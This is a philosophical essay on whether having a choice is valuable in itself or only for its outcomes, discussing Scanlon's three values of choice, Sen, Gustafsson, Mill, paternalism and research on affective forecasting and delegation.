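# The Value of Choice Itself, Beyond the Outcomes It Secures

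## What it means to have a choice, and why its value is disputed

The value of choice is a subject in moral and political philosophy to which economists have also contributed a good deal. It concerns the reasons people have to make their own decisions about their lives, and whether those reasons still hold when someone else would decide as well or better. Suppose Anna and Ben hold the same insurance policy and paid the same price for it. Anna bought it after weighing it against the money she would save by going without. Ben lives under a law that requires everyone to buy it, though he would have bought it anyway. Both policies pay out the same sums. Is Anna better off than Ben?

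Many people feel that Anna has something Ben lacks, but find it hard to say what, since it is not money or cover. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, the source of the insurance example, Johan Gustafsson (2020) argues that choice has value only for what it leads to, and Anna's choice led to nothing that Ben lacked. Others think the feeling is sound and have offered several accounts of what Anna has.

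### Having a choice and making one

The English word "choice" can refer to the act of selecting, as in "she made a choice," or to the situation a person is in, as in "she was faced with this choice." T. M. Scanlon built a theory on this difference in *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Oxford lectures. Having a choice, as opposed to making one, is being in a situation where what happens depends on how one responds to the alternatives. Scanlon counts how desirable the alternatives are and what the person knows about them as part of that situation.

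A person can have a choice without making one, like a voter who forgets that it is polling day, and can also make a choice without having one. In *Autonomy and Options*, the political philosopher Wall imagines someone who believes she has a range of options, thinks them over and settles on the one she judges best, when in fact it was the only one open to her. Although she went through the whole process of choosing, Wall expects her to judge, on finding out, that her choice lacked something significant. His explanation is that leading one's own life depends partly on what one could have done had one decided differently.

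If Ben had never heard of the law and had spent the same evening as Anna over the same brochures, their deliberations would have matched step for step. The only difference would be that Anna could have changed the outcome by changing her mind, and Ben could not. Ben too can get whatever good there is in thinking a matter through, so the puzzle about the two of them is about having a choice.

A person's option set is the collection of things that could come about for them in a situation. On Gustafsson's definition, an option belongs to the set if the person can choose it or if the situation forces it on them, and the person must end up with exactly one of the options. Anna's option set is {buy insurance, skip insurance}, and Ben's is {buy insurance}.

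It sounds odd to call the single member of Ben's set an option. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer has objected that no option set has only one member, because anyone who is free to do a thing is also free to refrain from it. Gustafsson answers that the lone member need not be an action and may be something that simply happens to the person. A real insurance law would usually let Ben refuse and pay a fine, so the example works only if we assume he has no such second option.

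A person's option set consists of what they can actually do. Nobody forbids a penniless man to buy insurance, but buying it is not among his options. Some writers would deny that he lacks any freedom. Amartya Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) cites Frank Knight, an earlier economist, who thought it a misuse of words to describe being unable to afford something as a loss of freedom and preferred to call it a loss of power. Sen thinks the label may not matter much, as long as people who call it "power" give it the importance it deserves. One could also define option sets by what the law permits, and Gustafsson thinks his argument would still hold with suitable changes.

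The outcome is the member of the set that comes about, with whatever follows from it. Anna and Ben have different option sets and the same outcome. Whether a person would have chosen that outcome is a separate matter, as illustrated by an example from another of Sen's works, which Gustafsson discusses. A man spends a Sunday reading *Cymbeline*, which he picked from his own shelves. Suppose someone had instead forced him to read a matinee idol's memoirs, or ordered him to read *Cymbeline*, which he would have picked anyway. Sen holds that either kind of compulsion reduces the man's freedom, but that it would be absurd to call him equally unfree in both cases.

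Gustafsson replies that neither kind leaves the man any freedom of choice, so Sen must have in mind a wider freedom that includes the freedom to lead the life one would choose. That seems the better way to describe the case. The man ordered to read *Cymbeline* gets the book he wants but has no say in getting it, and the same is true of Ben and his insurance.

### Good as a means and good in itself

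Something has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else. Money is the usual example, and Sen cites Aristotle for it. Choice has instrumental value too. Scanlon gives the example of ordering in a restaurant. He wants a meal he will like, and he is more likely to get one if he chooses from the menu himself. When the food is unfamiliar, the same wish may be a reason to let a friend order.

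Something has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake. Most people think of enjoyment this way, and don't need a pleasant afternoon with friends to serve some further purpose. Something can be both intrinsically valuable and useful, as health probably is, and Sen points out that freedom's usefulness is no evidence that it is merely useful.

Few people deny that choice is useful, but there is disagreement over whether it is also good in itself, and this disagreement does not follow the divide between left and right. On Sen's account, Milton Friedman defended people's being "free to choose" mainly because freedom is so productive, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner likewise justified individual freedoms by their effects on income and the use of resources. James Buchanan, who was not a socialist, and Karl Marx both defended liberty without relying on its results.

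If having a choice is intrinsically valuable, then, other things being equal, it is better to face Anna's options than Ben's, even though both end up with the policy. If its value is purely instrumental, Anna's options are no better, because the extra one made no difference to the outcome. Gustafsson uses a similar comparison to explain the claim that choice has intrinsic value. He then argues formally that the claim is false, starting from conditions he thinks any such value would have to meet.

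### Self-determination and paternalism

Self-determination is deciding the matters of one's own life for oneself. Philosophers more often write of autonomy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines as an individual's capacity for self-determination or self-governance. Having this capacity is different from using it. A prisoner may be perfectly able to run his own life but have little chance to do so. A woman uses the capacity when she leaves a secure job to train as a nurse against her whole family's advice, even if they are right about the money.

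Self-determination mostly concerns long stretches of a life, so a person doesn't lose it when a friend orders one meal for them. A person can also lack it in only one part of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general although some of them cannot control their smoking.

Views differ on why choice matters. Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of well-being, alongside others such as knowledge and achievement, so people who run their own lives are to that extent better off. He sets aside the widespread view that others must respect a person's decisions whether or not doing so benefits that person. Many people think, for example, that a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment even when the treatment would clearly be best for her overall. Well-being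 alone has trouble explaining why the doctor must. So two people can agree that the patient should decide but disagree about what would be lost if she did not.

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or substituting one's own, for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will benefit them. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and rules that close a beach when no lifeguard is on duty. The law that binds Ben is paternalist if the legislators passed it purely to protect people like him from their own imprudence. If they passed it so that the people he injures would get their money, it is not paternalist, even though it leaves him the same options. A friend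 who keeps someone's car keys during a party because the owner asked him to is not a paternalist either.

Some of the hard cases depend on what counts as interference. A wife hides her sleeping pills so that her husband, who may be suicidal, cannot use them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear that she has limited his liberty or his autonomy. A father who doubts one child's sense with money leaves his money to another child, with instructions to use it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim on the inheritance, so it is difficult to say what the father has interfered with.

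Disputes over particular paternalist laws are often about how much a choice is worth. In Scanlon's example, some people count it a significant loss when the threat of a fine, or even the brief sound of a buzzer, pressures them to buckle their seat belts. Scanlon considers the loss trivial and thinks the choice under pressure is the more valuable one to have. The two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed on all the accident statistics.

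### The sceptic's argument

Some sceptics doubt that choice has any value of its own. If a woman can have either A or B and would choose A, then removing B still leaves her with A and everything that follows from it. The sceptics see no reason to think that having B available was good for her, since it made no difference to anything that happened to her.

As Sen explains, the standard economic theory of the consumer uses this reasoning. A shopper's budget set contains every basket of goods she can afford. In this theory, the set is only as valuable as the basket she would pick from it. If ninety-nine of a hundred affordable baskets became unavailable but her favourite remained, she would be just as well off as before, according to the theory.

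Sen complains that people often go further and infer that, because the shopper takes home the same basket, her freedom is the same too. This does not follow, because how much freedom a person has is a separate question from how much that freedom matters to her well-being. The shopper with only one basket available obviously has less freedom than she had. The sceptic has to claim that this loss does not reduce her well-being.

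In that form the argument is harder to dismiss, and it applies well beyond shopping. If it is correct, anyone who could reliably predict what each person would pick could remove every other option without making anyone worse off.

A good deal hangs on the words "would take A". Outside of examples nobody knows this for certain beforehand, often including the woman herself, and a sceptic can happily agree that she should keep B in case she turns out to want it. The sceptic's point concerns the case where one grants that she would have taken A regardless. There are several ways to resist it:

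- B was worth having before she decided, as cover against the chance that she would want it, and the fact that she left it alone does not cancel what it was worth then.
- The outcomes are not really the same, because what a person does depends partly on what else they could have done: someone who goes hungry with food on the table is fasting, and someone with no food is starving.
- Scanlon, who counts getting what suits one as only one of three kinds of value in choice, would add that a result she picked can express her own taste or feeling, and that taking B away may mark her as unfit to decide.
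- With B on offer she is responsible for having turned it down, which is why the philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks that someone with ten options has more than someone with only the best of them.
- A life that happens to go as she would like, but that she does not control, is not a life she leads on her own terms, as Wall argues.
- Even if she lost nothing, whoever took B away had no business settling the matter for her.

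Sen's example of fasting shows that it can be hard to say whether two outcomes are the same. Two people starve, one because he has no food and the other because his religion tells him not to eat. Sen thinks the second is in a better situation overall. Gustafsson points out that even if we count fasting and starving as different outcomes, what separates them is still a fact about what the man could have chosen. To simplify the discussion, he therefore leaves such facts out of his descriptions of options. A defender of choice may fairly reply that the religious man set out to fast, so a description that omits fasting omits the reason he went hungry.

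*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others*, an article in medical ethics, argues that exercising one's rational capacities is a mental activity that does not require real options, so even a slave can do it. So can Ben, alone with his brochures and ignorant of the law. This counts against another possible reply to the sceptic, that choosing is good because it exercises a person's reason. If there is something good about having B, it must lie at least partly outside the chooser's mind, in what she is able to bring about or in how other people relate to her.

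## Choice as a means to what suits the chooser

The most obvious benefit of having a choice is that it can bring people results they will like. Of the three kinds of value Scanlon finds in choice, this one depends most on how well people actually choose.

Scanlon's larger aim is to explain why it matters morally that a person chose something. Most people think, for example, that someone who knowingly risked a loss has less reason to complain than someone who had no say. His explanation starts from the reasons people have for wanting a choice. He set it out in his 1986 lectures, gave a later version in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and summarised it in a short article for the journal *Think*, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). His collection *Morality and Responsibility* (2025) reprints the article.

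Scanlon later changed some of these names. The value of getting a result that suits the chooser is "predictive" or "instrumental" in the lectures and only "instrumental" afterwards. The value of a result that expresses the chooser's own taste or feeling is "demonstrative" in the lectures, "representative" in the 1998 book, as Voorhoeve's *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* sets out, and "representational" in the 2013 article, where Scanlon admits that the word is slightly obscure. Only "symbolic" value, which comes from not being marked as incompetent, has the same name in all three.

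Scanlon does not claim that these values exclude one another or that they are the only ones. A woman furnishing her flat may want chairs she will find comfortable and also a room that reflects her taste. Since there may be other values, showing that a choice has none of these three does not prove it worthless.

### Ordering from the menu

In Scanlon's restaurant example, the diner orders before he eats, so he is in effect predicting what he will want when the food arrives. Having the choice is useful to him if he predicts well, which is why Scanlon first called this value predictive. The same reasoning applies if his goal is something other than enjoyment, such as a cheap meal or one that won't keep him awake.

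Scanlon calls this value conditional, because it depends on what the person is choosing and in what state. His diner may know nothing about the cuisine, be drunk, or be too eager to impress his companions with his French or his ability to swallow highly seasoned food. In the 2013 article the menu is in Chinese, which Scanlon can't read. In each case the diner still has a choice, but his order is a less reliable guide to what he will enjoy.

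The value is also relative to how else the dish might get picked. A diner who chooses fairly well has good reason to order for himself if he would otherwise get whatever the cooks want to use up. He has less reason if a friend who grew up on the food would order for him, even though his own skill is the same in both cases.

A choice can therefore have negative instrumental value. Scanlon gives the example of a person who tends to choose badly when drunk, and says it might be bad for that person to have the choice in that state.

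An example from the 1998 book, which Voorhoeve adapts, shows the same thing happening to someone sober. Officials are removing hazardous material from a town and warn everyone to stay indoors. The warning makes one woman so curious that she goes to look, and she is harmed. Scanlon grants that she would have been better off without the warning, but he still thinks the officials gave her something of value, because such a warning is enough to keep most people safe. Voorhoeve objects that one cannot measure her opportunity by what other people achieve with theirs. Voorhoeve is surely right about what the choice was worth to this woman as a means to staying healthy. Scanlon's general measure is for judging policies, where officials don't know in advance who the curious person will be.

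In the lectures, Scanlon defines the "fully individualized value" of a choice as the value a particular person *should* put on it beforehand, given their values and propensities. This may differ from the value they do put on it, so people can be wrong about how useful their own choices are to them. The drunk diner, for example, may wrongly think he is ordering well.

The diner's choice can have outside causes and still be a good guide to what he will enjoy. If he likes chillies because his parents cooked with them, his order still reflects his tastes. But if electrical stimulation of his brain caused his order, it would break the connection between what he orders and what he likes.

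### When handing the choice over pays

Some invented figures help here. Suppose a sober diner picks a dish he enjoys 70% of the time. A friend who knows the cuisine picks one he enjoys 85% of the time. When drunk, the diner manages only 40%. Suppose also that a dish taken at random from the menu would please him half the time. The instrumental value of having the choice is then his own success rate minus that of whatever would replace him. In percentage points:

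| | If the friend would order instead | If the dish would be random |
|---|---|---|
| Diner sober | −15 | +20 |
| Diner drunk | −45 | −10 |

Over twenty dinners when the diner is sober, his friend would choose seventeen meals he enjoys, compared with fourteen if he ordered for himself. If he cares only about having good meals, he should let her order. He should let a less expert friend, who is right 60% of the time, order for him only when he is drunk.

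Success rates don't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose an enjoyable meal is worth 10 to the diner, a dull one 0, and a reaction to his nut allergy −200. The friend still gets him a good meal 85% of the time, but 5% of the time she forgets the allergy and he has a reaction. Her ordering is now worth an average of 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 per dinner, while his own is worth 7 because he never forgets. He should order for himself even though he will have more dull meals.

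The diner could also ask his friend what is good and then order it. If he follows her advice, he does as well as if she had ordered, and he can still overrule her when he knows something she doesn't, such as that he feels queasy. He gains from giving up the final say only if he would overrule her when he shouldn't. A drunk diner probably would, so he gains more from letting her choose than from hearing good advice, and the best time to hand over the choice is before he starts drinking.

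All of this assumes that he knows the friend is a good judge. Delegating is itself a choice, and its instrumental value depends on how well he can tell good judges from people who are merely confident.

### Mill on who knows best

How often are people like the sober diner whose only alternative is a random dish, and how often are they like the drunk with an expert friend? John Stuart Mill gives the best-known answer in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that nobody may stop an adult, for that adult's own good, from doing what he likes with his own life, partly because each person is the best judge of his own interests. This premise combines a claim about motive with a claim about knowledge.

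Mill's claim about motive is that each person is "the person most interested in his own well-being". He thinks other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison, except in cases of strong personal attachment, and that society's interest is only "fractional, and altogether indirect". His claim about knowledge is that even the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else.

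Either claim can be true without the other. A waiter may know which dishes customers send back, yet recommend one of them because the manager wants to sell it. A grandmother may want her grandson to eat well, but not have noticed that he no longer likes her stew.

Mill adds that outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to a particular person. He also suspects that the public mostly consults its own preferences when it judges how other people live, so when it interferes, it probably does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". He makes a similar point about variety of taste when he says that a man can't get a coat to fit unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouseful to choose from.

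These are good arguments against a public that doesn't know the person, and against a law that must choose for drunk and sober alike. They have little force against the friend in the restaurant, who knows the diner's tastes, cares whether he enjoys himself, and orders only because he asked her to. Mill is happy for people to press advice on one another, provided that each remains the final judge in his own affairs. (He also thinks that a person's own way of living is best simply because it is his own, but this is a separate argument that doesn't depend on anyone's being a good judge.)

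Mill's claim about knowledge is also limited to the means a person has of knowing their own feelings and circumstances. A woman may know better than anyone that she is tired and hates crowds, and still be wrong about whether she would enjoy Venice in August. Her choice of holiday has instrumental value only if she is right about that.

### How well people predict what they will like

Psychologists call predictions of one's own future feelings affective forecasts, and much of the research is about how these go wrong. Psychologists often find that people overestimate how strongly they will react to an event and how long the feeling will last. For example, people expect to be more miserable after their candidate loses an election than they turn out to be. The Happier Lives Institute's review, *Affective forecasting*, adds that people project their present feelings onto their future selves, as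 when a hungry diner orders too much.

But according to *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, the conclusion that people generally get the intensity of their feelings wrong is too simple, since some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts. Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded, because people are better at predicting how they will feel about an event than how they will feel in general some time after it. And as Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, several of the studies concern specific and often rare events such as elections, which are quite different from everyday choices like what to have for dinner.

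A mistake about how much someone will enjoy the options lowers the value of their choice only if it changes how they rank those options. If a diner expects to enjoy every dish twice as much as he actually will, he still orders the one he will like best. So evidence that people overestimate their reactions doesn't by itself show that they choose badly.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments that are more worrying for Mill. In one, as National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes it, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some based the prediction on the man's photo and a profile he had written. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date. Then, before the date, the researchers gave each woman the information she had lacked, so they all went in knowing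 the same things. The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors about half as large. The second experiment, on how students would feel about an evaluation by their peers, had a similar result. In both, participants wrongly believed that information about the event itself would be the better guide.

The studies were small, with 25 and 88 participants, and covered brief experiences among undergraduates. The woman going on the date made the prediction in both conditions, so the comparison was between two kinds of information, not two choosers. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) overstates the result with the line that other people know more about our happiness than we do. Gilbert and colleagues found that a person predicts better after hearing how someone else got on, and she can use that information while still choosing for herself. The worry is that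 she may not ask for it, because she expects it to be less useful than it is.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compares people's forecasts of how they would rate a film they had not yet seen with the forecasts of four recommender systems, which predict ratings from data on many users. The viewers predicted their ratings more accurately, but the three systems that the researchers had trained ranked films about as well as the viewers did. Choosing a film depends on the ranking, so on this evidence viewers have no clear advantage or disadvantage compared with the software. Whether software that predicted better should be the one to choose is a separate question. Adding the viewers' forecasts also improved predictions that already used all the information the systems had, which fits Mill's view that people know things about themselves that outsiders don't.

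People are worse at predicting what they will do than these results might suggest. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews evidence that they underestimate how long their tasks will take and overestimate how often they will be generous. Outside observers often do better, partly because they consider what usually happens, while the person considers their own plans. This matters when an option is only good if the chooser follows through. A man who buys a year's gym membership may be right that he would enjoy being fit but wrong that he will go, and his sister might have predicted that he wouldn't. But observers can be too hopeful as well. The study itself found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals.

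People can also be wrong about why they want something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting help with an email, but urgency did not predict when they wanted it. Someone can still choose well while misdescribing her reasons. The mistake matters more when she instructs a delegate to choose for her, because the delegate will act on her description.

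The evidence weakens the claim about knowledge mainly where the experience is new to the person and someone else has already had it, or where the result depends on the person's own future conduct. It does little to weaken the claim that people know their present feelings and circumstances best, and it hardly bears on the claim about motive. The woman who reported on her speed date had nothing to gain from what the next woman did, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the person with better information also has something to gain, like the waiter with the unsold fish. But the claim about motive has a separate weakness. Scanlon's diner may care more about his own dinner than anyone else does and still order the hottest curry to impress the others at the table.

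### Getting better by choosing

The figures so far are based on a fixed level of skill for the diner. Mill thinks that judgement improves with use, as muscles do, and that a person who merely follows custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". This gives people a reason to make some choices themselves even when others would currently choose better for them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the sober diner starts at 70% and improves by one percentage point each time he orders for himself, up to a limit of 95%. The friend remains at 85%. He does worse than she would for his first fifteen dinners, draws level at the sixteenth, and has made up the earlier shortfall by the thirty-third. If he eats there every week, that takes about eight months. If he is a tourist with one evening in the city, he should let the friend order.

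This kind of improvement requires feedback. The diner has to eat what he ordered and notice whether he liked it, so he learns less from imagining what he would have picked. People get little of this practice with choices they make once or twice in a lifetime, such as whether to have children. Parents rely on the same reasoning when they let a child waste her pocket money, and they sensibly begin with small sums.

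This value can count in favour of a choice that will probably turn out badly, but it is still instrumental, because practice is good here for the better results it leads to later. If an afternoon's lesson would give the diner the same skill, he would lose nothing by skipping the bad dinners. Once his palate has stopped improving, he no longer has this reason to order his own food.

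## Choice as an expression of the chooser

Scanlon admits that if his only aim in choosing an anniversary present for his wife were to get something she would like, it would be better to let her choose it. But he also wants to choose it himself, because a present he chose reflects his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion, and this gives it a special meaning.

Choosing a gift can have representative value, which can remain when the choice no longer has instrumental value. If a shop knew a man's habits well enough, it could deliver, on the morning of his anniversary, the same brooch he would have chosen after an afternoon of looking. Choosing it himself would not help him get the right brooch and would take up his afternoon, but he would still have a reason to go and look.

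"Demonstrative", the word in the lectures, suggests showing something to somebody, and a present does have a recipient. Scanlon's other examples don't need one. He wants to choose the furniture for his flat and the pictures for its walls, though a decorator or an art expert might do it better, and he wants to write his own lectures, though a talented graduate student might write better ones. He could want this even for a room that no visitor ever sees. He feels the same way, more strongly, about what career to follow, where to work and how to live. (With these larger decisions, people may also mind the suggestion that they are unfit to make them, which is a matter of symbolic value.)

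Expressing oneself through a choice may leave other people worse off. Ugly pictures affect only the man who lives with them. But if the graduate student would write better lectures, the audience loses out when the lecturer writes his own, and the wife loses out when her husband chooses the present, unless she too would rather have one he chose. So representative value gives a person a reason that other people's interests can outweigh. A surgeon who wanted an operation to express his own skill should not act on that wish when a colleague would do it more safely.

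Choosing something does not always make it better. Part of what the wife likes about the present may be that she did not choose it. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, reports and sets out to answer a related complaint from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought Sen had an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what is in it. That complaint would be fair against anyone who wanted every part of a life to express the person living it. Scanlon claims only that people often have reason to value choice as an expression of themselves, so someone who loves a table she inherited from her grandmother is not a counterexample.

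### Help, advice and delegation

Scanlon is specific about what his present might indicate. It might show how much the occasion matters to him, through the time he was willing to spend. It might show that he remembers what his wife likes and pays attention to it, or that he has the imagination and skill to come up with something unusual and amusing. The furniture would express his taste, and the lectures his judgement. Since these are different things, help with a choice can remove some of them and leave others:

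| What the present can express | He asks her sister for ideas, then picks | A shop assistant shows him three things and he picks one | A colleague buys it and he signs the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the occasion matters to him | Yes, since asking takes trouble | A little | Barely |
| Memory of and care for what she likes | Partly, since some of the memory is the sister's | Yes, if he picks with her in mind | No, unless he told the colleague what to look for |
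| His taste | Yes | Only among the three | No |
| His imagination and skill | Not if the idea was the sister's | No | No |
| His judgement | Yes | Only among the three | Only in his choice of colleague |

The exception in the last column matters because a present can still express what he put into his instructions, even if someone else buys it. Suppose he tells his colleague that his wife was upset about losing her good secateurs, and that she likes the old-fashioned kind with wooden handles. The present will then express his memory and care quite well. If he says only "something nice, about fifty pounds", little in the present will come from him except the money.

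Advice takes away less of a choice's value as an expression of the chooser, because the chooser can weigh it. In the printed version of his lectures, Scanlon thanks several audiences for criticism and, in a footnote, credits one idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit. The lectures still express his judgement, since he decided which criticisms were good.

This depends on his ability to follow the criticisms. In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, Karlan points out that a reader can check an argument in a book before deciding whether to rely on it, while someone who gets only a recommendation from an opaque computer model cannot check the reasoning behind it. That person can still accept or reject the recommendation, but accepting it expresses trust in the model more than a view about the question itself. A program that gave the actual reasons for its recommendation would be more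 like the sister.

The stage at which help comes also matters. Karlan describes Hallie, a hiring manager who gets over 250 applications for one job. Software that looks for markers of success in education and past jobs cuts them to 15. Hallie interviews six people and hires someone who does the job well. She also cares about treating applicants fairly, but Karlan thinks she has very likely failed to, because employers have tended to call back applicants with male, white-sounding names more often than others with identical CVs, and the spread of screening software has not ended this. The hire expresses Hallie's eye for a good candidate but not her commitment to fairness, because the software had rejected more than 230 people before she looked at anyone. If she had made the first cut herself and let the software rank the last 15, the result would have reflected more of what she cares about,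 though she might have been biased too.

Karlan writes about authenticity, which he defines, following the philosopher David Brink, as acting on the ideals one sincerely accepts, on reflection, at the time of acting. This is narrower than expressing oneself. Karlan imagines a philosopher who believes in the academic life, dislikes what corporate lawyers do, and applies to law school anyway for the money and prestige. The decision is inauthentic, but it still expresses something about him. Karlan also doesn't count picking chocolate ice cream over vanilla as authentic, because no commitment is at stake. Choosing a sofa may involve no commitment either, but Scanlon still wants his to reflect his taste.

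### When it is better not to have chosen

Because a result can express the chooser's attitudes, people sometimes have reason to want one that doesn't. Scanlon imagines that a friend of his and a stranger are competing for a job. He might prefer that the decision not depend on him, so that the outcome clearly need not reflect his view of their merits or how he balances merit against loyalty. Even if he is an excellent judge of candidates, either choice can be read as a verdict on the friendship.

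Scanlon's other example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which an SS man at Auschwitz tells a mother, Sophie, that she may keep one of her two children but will lose both unless she chooses. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for Sophie if the man had chosen, because then nobody could see the result as a sign that she loved one child more than the other.

Sophie need not have loved one child more. The choice is bad for her partly because people, including Sophie herself, could wrongly take it to show that she did. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. Sophie may not rank her children at all, but being forced to choose makes it look as though she does.

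She can't escape by refusing to choose. Once the SS man has made the result depend on her response, silence is also a response, and it means both children die. Having the choice harms her even before she makes it. Scanlon could at least withdraw from the hiring committee, but if he nominated a replacement who can't stand his friend, the result would still reflect his judgement.

The unbearable guilt the choice caused Sophie is certainly a large part of why it was bad for her. If it were the only reason, the choice's disvalue would be instrumental. But she feels guilty because of what she takes the choice to mean, and most people would think that a mother who felt nothing afterwards had still been harmed.

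### Whether "chosen by me" is one more outcome

A sceptic can accept all these examples but deny that they involve a separate kind of value. The husband wants a certain result, a present that he chose, and choosing is his means to it, just as ordering is a diner's means to a meal he will like. On this view, representative value is instrumental value with a more detailed description of the result. Scanlon's 2013 wording lends some support to this objection, since he writes that it is the outcome that has a different meaning when it expresses our tastes.

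Sen worked out this kind of redescription in detail for his two hungry men, one fasting and the other without food. He calls the things a person does or is "functionings", and he proposes to "refine" them by including the alternatives. He writes x/S for choosing x from the set of options S. If S is {eat, go hungry} and T is {go hungry}, the man who fasts has hungry/S and the man without food has hungry/T, which are now different results.

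A religious man might rank them like this, from best to worst:

1. hungry/S (he fasts)
2. eat/S (he has a normal meal)
3. hungry/T (he starves)

A person who is fasting falls from the best option on his list to the worst if someone takes away the food he was not going to eat. Sen concludes that losing the opportunity to eat is a substantive loss even for the person who fasts. This is a reply to sceptics who think removing an option is harmless if the person would not have taken it.

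So a theory that judges everything by outcomes can incorporate this point, explain the cases of the husband and the religious man, and still keep the simple rule that the best choice is the one with the best outcome. Sen discusses the significance of the act of choosing as part of maximizing behaviour, and allows that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses.

Refining the options in this way means that the theory rules out much less. Economists usually expect choices to meet a condition called Property α, which says that if someone picks x from a set, and the set then shrinks but still contains x, they should pick x again. Sen describes a sensible person who violates it. He might read *The Times* when he is free to read any newspaper or none. If the government banned all the others, he might read a banned one or, if that were impossible, no newspaper at all.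 He would then be refusing in the smaller set what he picked from the larger one. Under the refined description he has not violated the condition, because *The Times* chosen freely was never available in the smaller set. But no refined option belongs to two different sets, so no one can ever violate the condition, which Sen says "demands nothing at all" in this form.

Describing outcomes so that they include the available options can record representative value but doesn't explain it. Suppose a shopper buys apples when the shop has apples, pears and bananas, but buys pears when the bananas have run out. Most people would suspect that she was confused or had changed her mind. If every difference in the options makes a different outcome, her choices give no reason for suspicion. To restore the suspicion, the theorist has to say that the availability of food matters to the man who is fasting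 but the availability of bananas doesn't matter to the shopper. That requires an account of when people have reason to care what else they could have chosen, which is the sort of account Scanlon's examples were meant to supply.

The theory also has to say whether the outcome matters equally to everyone or specially to the chooser. If it is simply good that a husband chooses his wife's present, then a third party might do well to take the choice away from one husband so that two others could choose. This seems a strange way to respect any of them. Some consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of acts depends on the value of outcomes, avoid the problem by letting each person rank outcomes from their own standpoint, so that a man's having chosen his own wife's present counts specially for him. They then give up a single ranking of outcomes that everyone should try to promote.

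Scanlon has a simpler reply. He says that choice matters for more than how well it promotes outcomes that people want "on other grounds". The diner wants a good meal for reasons that don't depend on his choosing it, so a friend can order it for him. But the husband's reasons for wanting "a present I chose" do depend on his choosing it, so even a better chooser cannot provide it by choosing in his place. This is true even if we call such a present an outcome.

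### Careless and random choices

Suppose the husband shuts his eyes, puts a finger on a page of a catalogue and orders whatever is under it, which turns out to be a vase. He had a choice and, in a thin sense, made one. But Scanlon requires here, as he does for the diner's order, that the choice be connected with the chooser's own preferences and values. That connection is missing, since the husband's finger landed on the vase regardless of what he thinks of vases or of his wife. His choice does express how little trouble he was willing to take, and his wife will be right to hold that against him if she finds out.

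A hasty choice can still express the chooser's taste. A woman with a good eye may choose a chair in ten seconds, and it will express her taste as well as if she had spent a week choosing. It won't express much effort, but that probably doesn't matter to her.

Choosing at random can also be a considered decision. If the husband has narrowed the field to two presents that he thinks equally right for his wife, he can toss a coin between them and lose almost nothing, because he has already put his care and judgement into the shortlist. Someone who has to pick between a friend and a stranger for a job might draw lots so that the result won't express a preference. Drawing lots will still express something about him, perhaps scruple, or perhaps cowardice if the stranger was plainly better.

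These cases are a problem for the redescription. Let S now be everything in the catalogue. In Sen's notation, the result is vase/S whether the husband chose the vase with his eyes shut or after an evening thinking about where his wife would put it. Adding who chose it doesn't distinguish the two cases, since he chose it both times. A theorist who wants the outcome to include what the husband cares about must also include how and why he chose, and the description of the present then contains a full account of his choosing it.

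## Choice as a mark of standing

Scanlon says in his lectures that when he eats with sophisticated friends, he might prefer to order for himself, even though he would probably eat better if a knowledgeable friend ordered for him. He would rather not admit in front of them how little he knows about food, wine and foreign cultures. He doesn't expect to enjoy the meal more, and if he barely understands the menu, his order won't express much of his taste either.

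His reason is what he calls the symbolic value of choice. A choice has symbolic value for a person when not having it would mark them as less competent than other people or as having a lower standing. In the 2013 article, Scanlon gives the example of teenagers, who have the usual reasons to choose their own clothes, since they know what they like and their clothes express their taste. But if their mothers insist on choosing for them, he thinks they may also reasonably feel humiliated. Suppose a mother knows her son so well that she buys exactly the jacket he would have bought. He likes it as much as if he had picked it himself, but he still wouldn't want his friends to know that she chose it.

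### The practice behind the symbol

Scanlon holds that choice has this value only where people normally make choices of that sort for themselves unless they are not competent to do so. Anyone who learns that a fifteen-year-old doesn't choose his own clothes can readily conclude that he can't be trusted to, or that his mother thinks he can't. Nobody draws that conclusion about a four-year-old, or about pupils who all wear the same school uniform. Similarly, a restaurant with a set menu doesn't embarrass its customers, even those who know little about food.

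The law requires Ben to buy insurance. If it binds everybody, he has no complaint of this kind. If Ben were an immigrant and the law bound only immigrants, on the ground that they are bad at looking after themselves, he would have such a complaint, even though his policy and his options would be the same. Scanlon similarly argues that laws restricting people for their own good are easier to justify when the tendency to choose badly is widespread, since lawmakers are then not treating any particular group as inferior.

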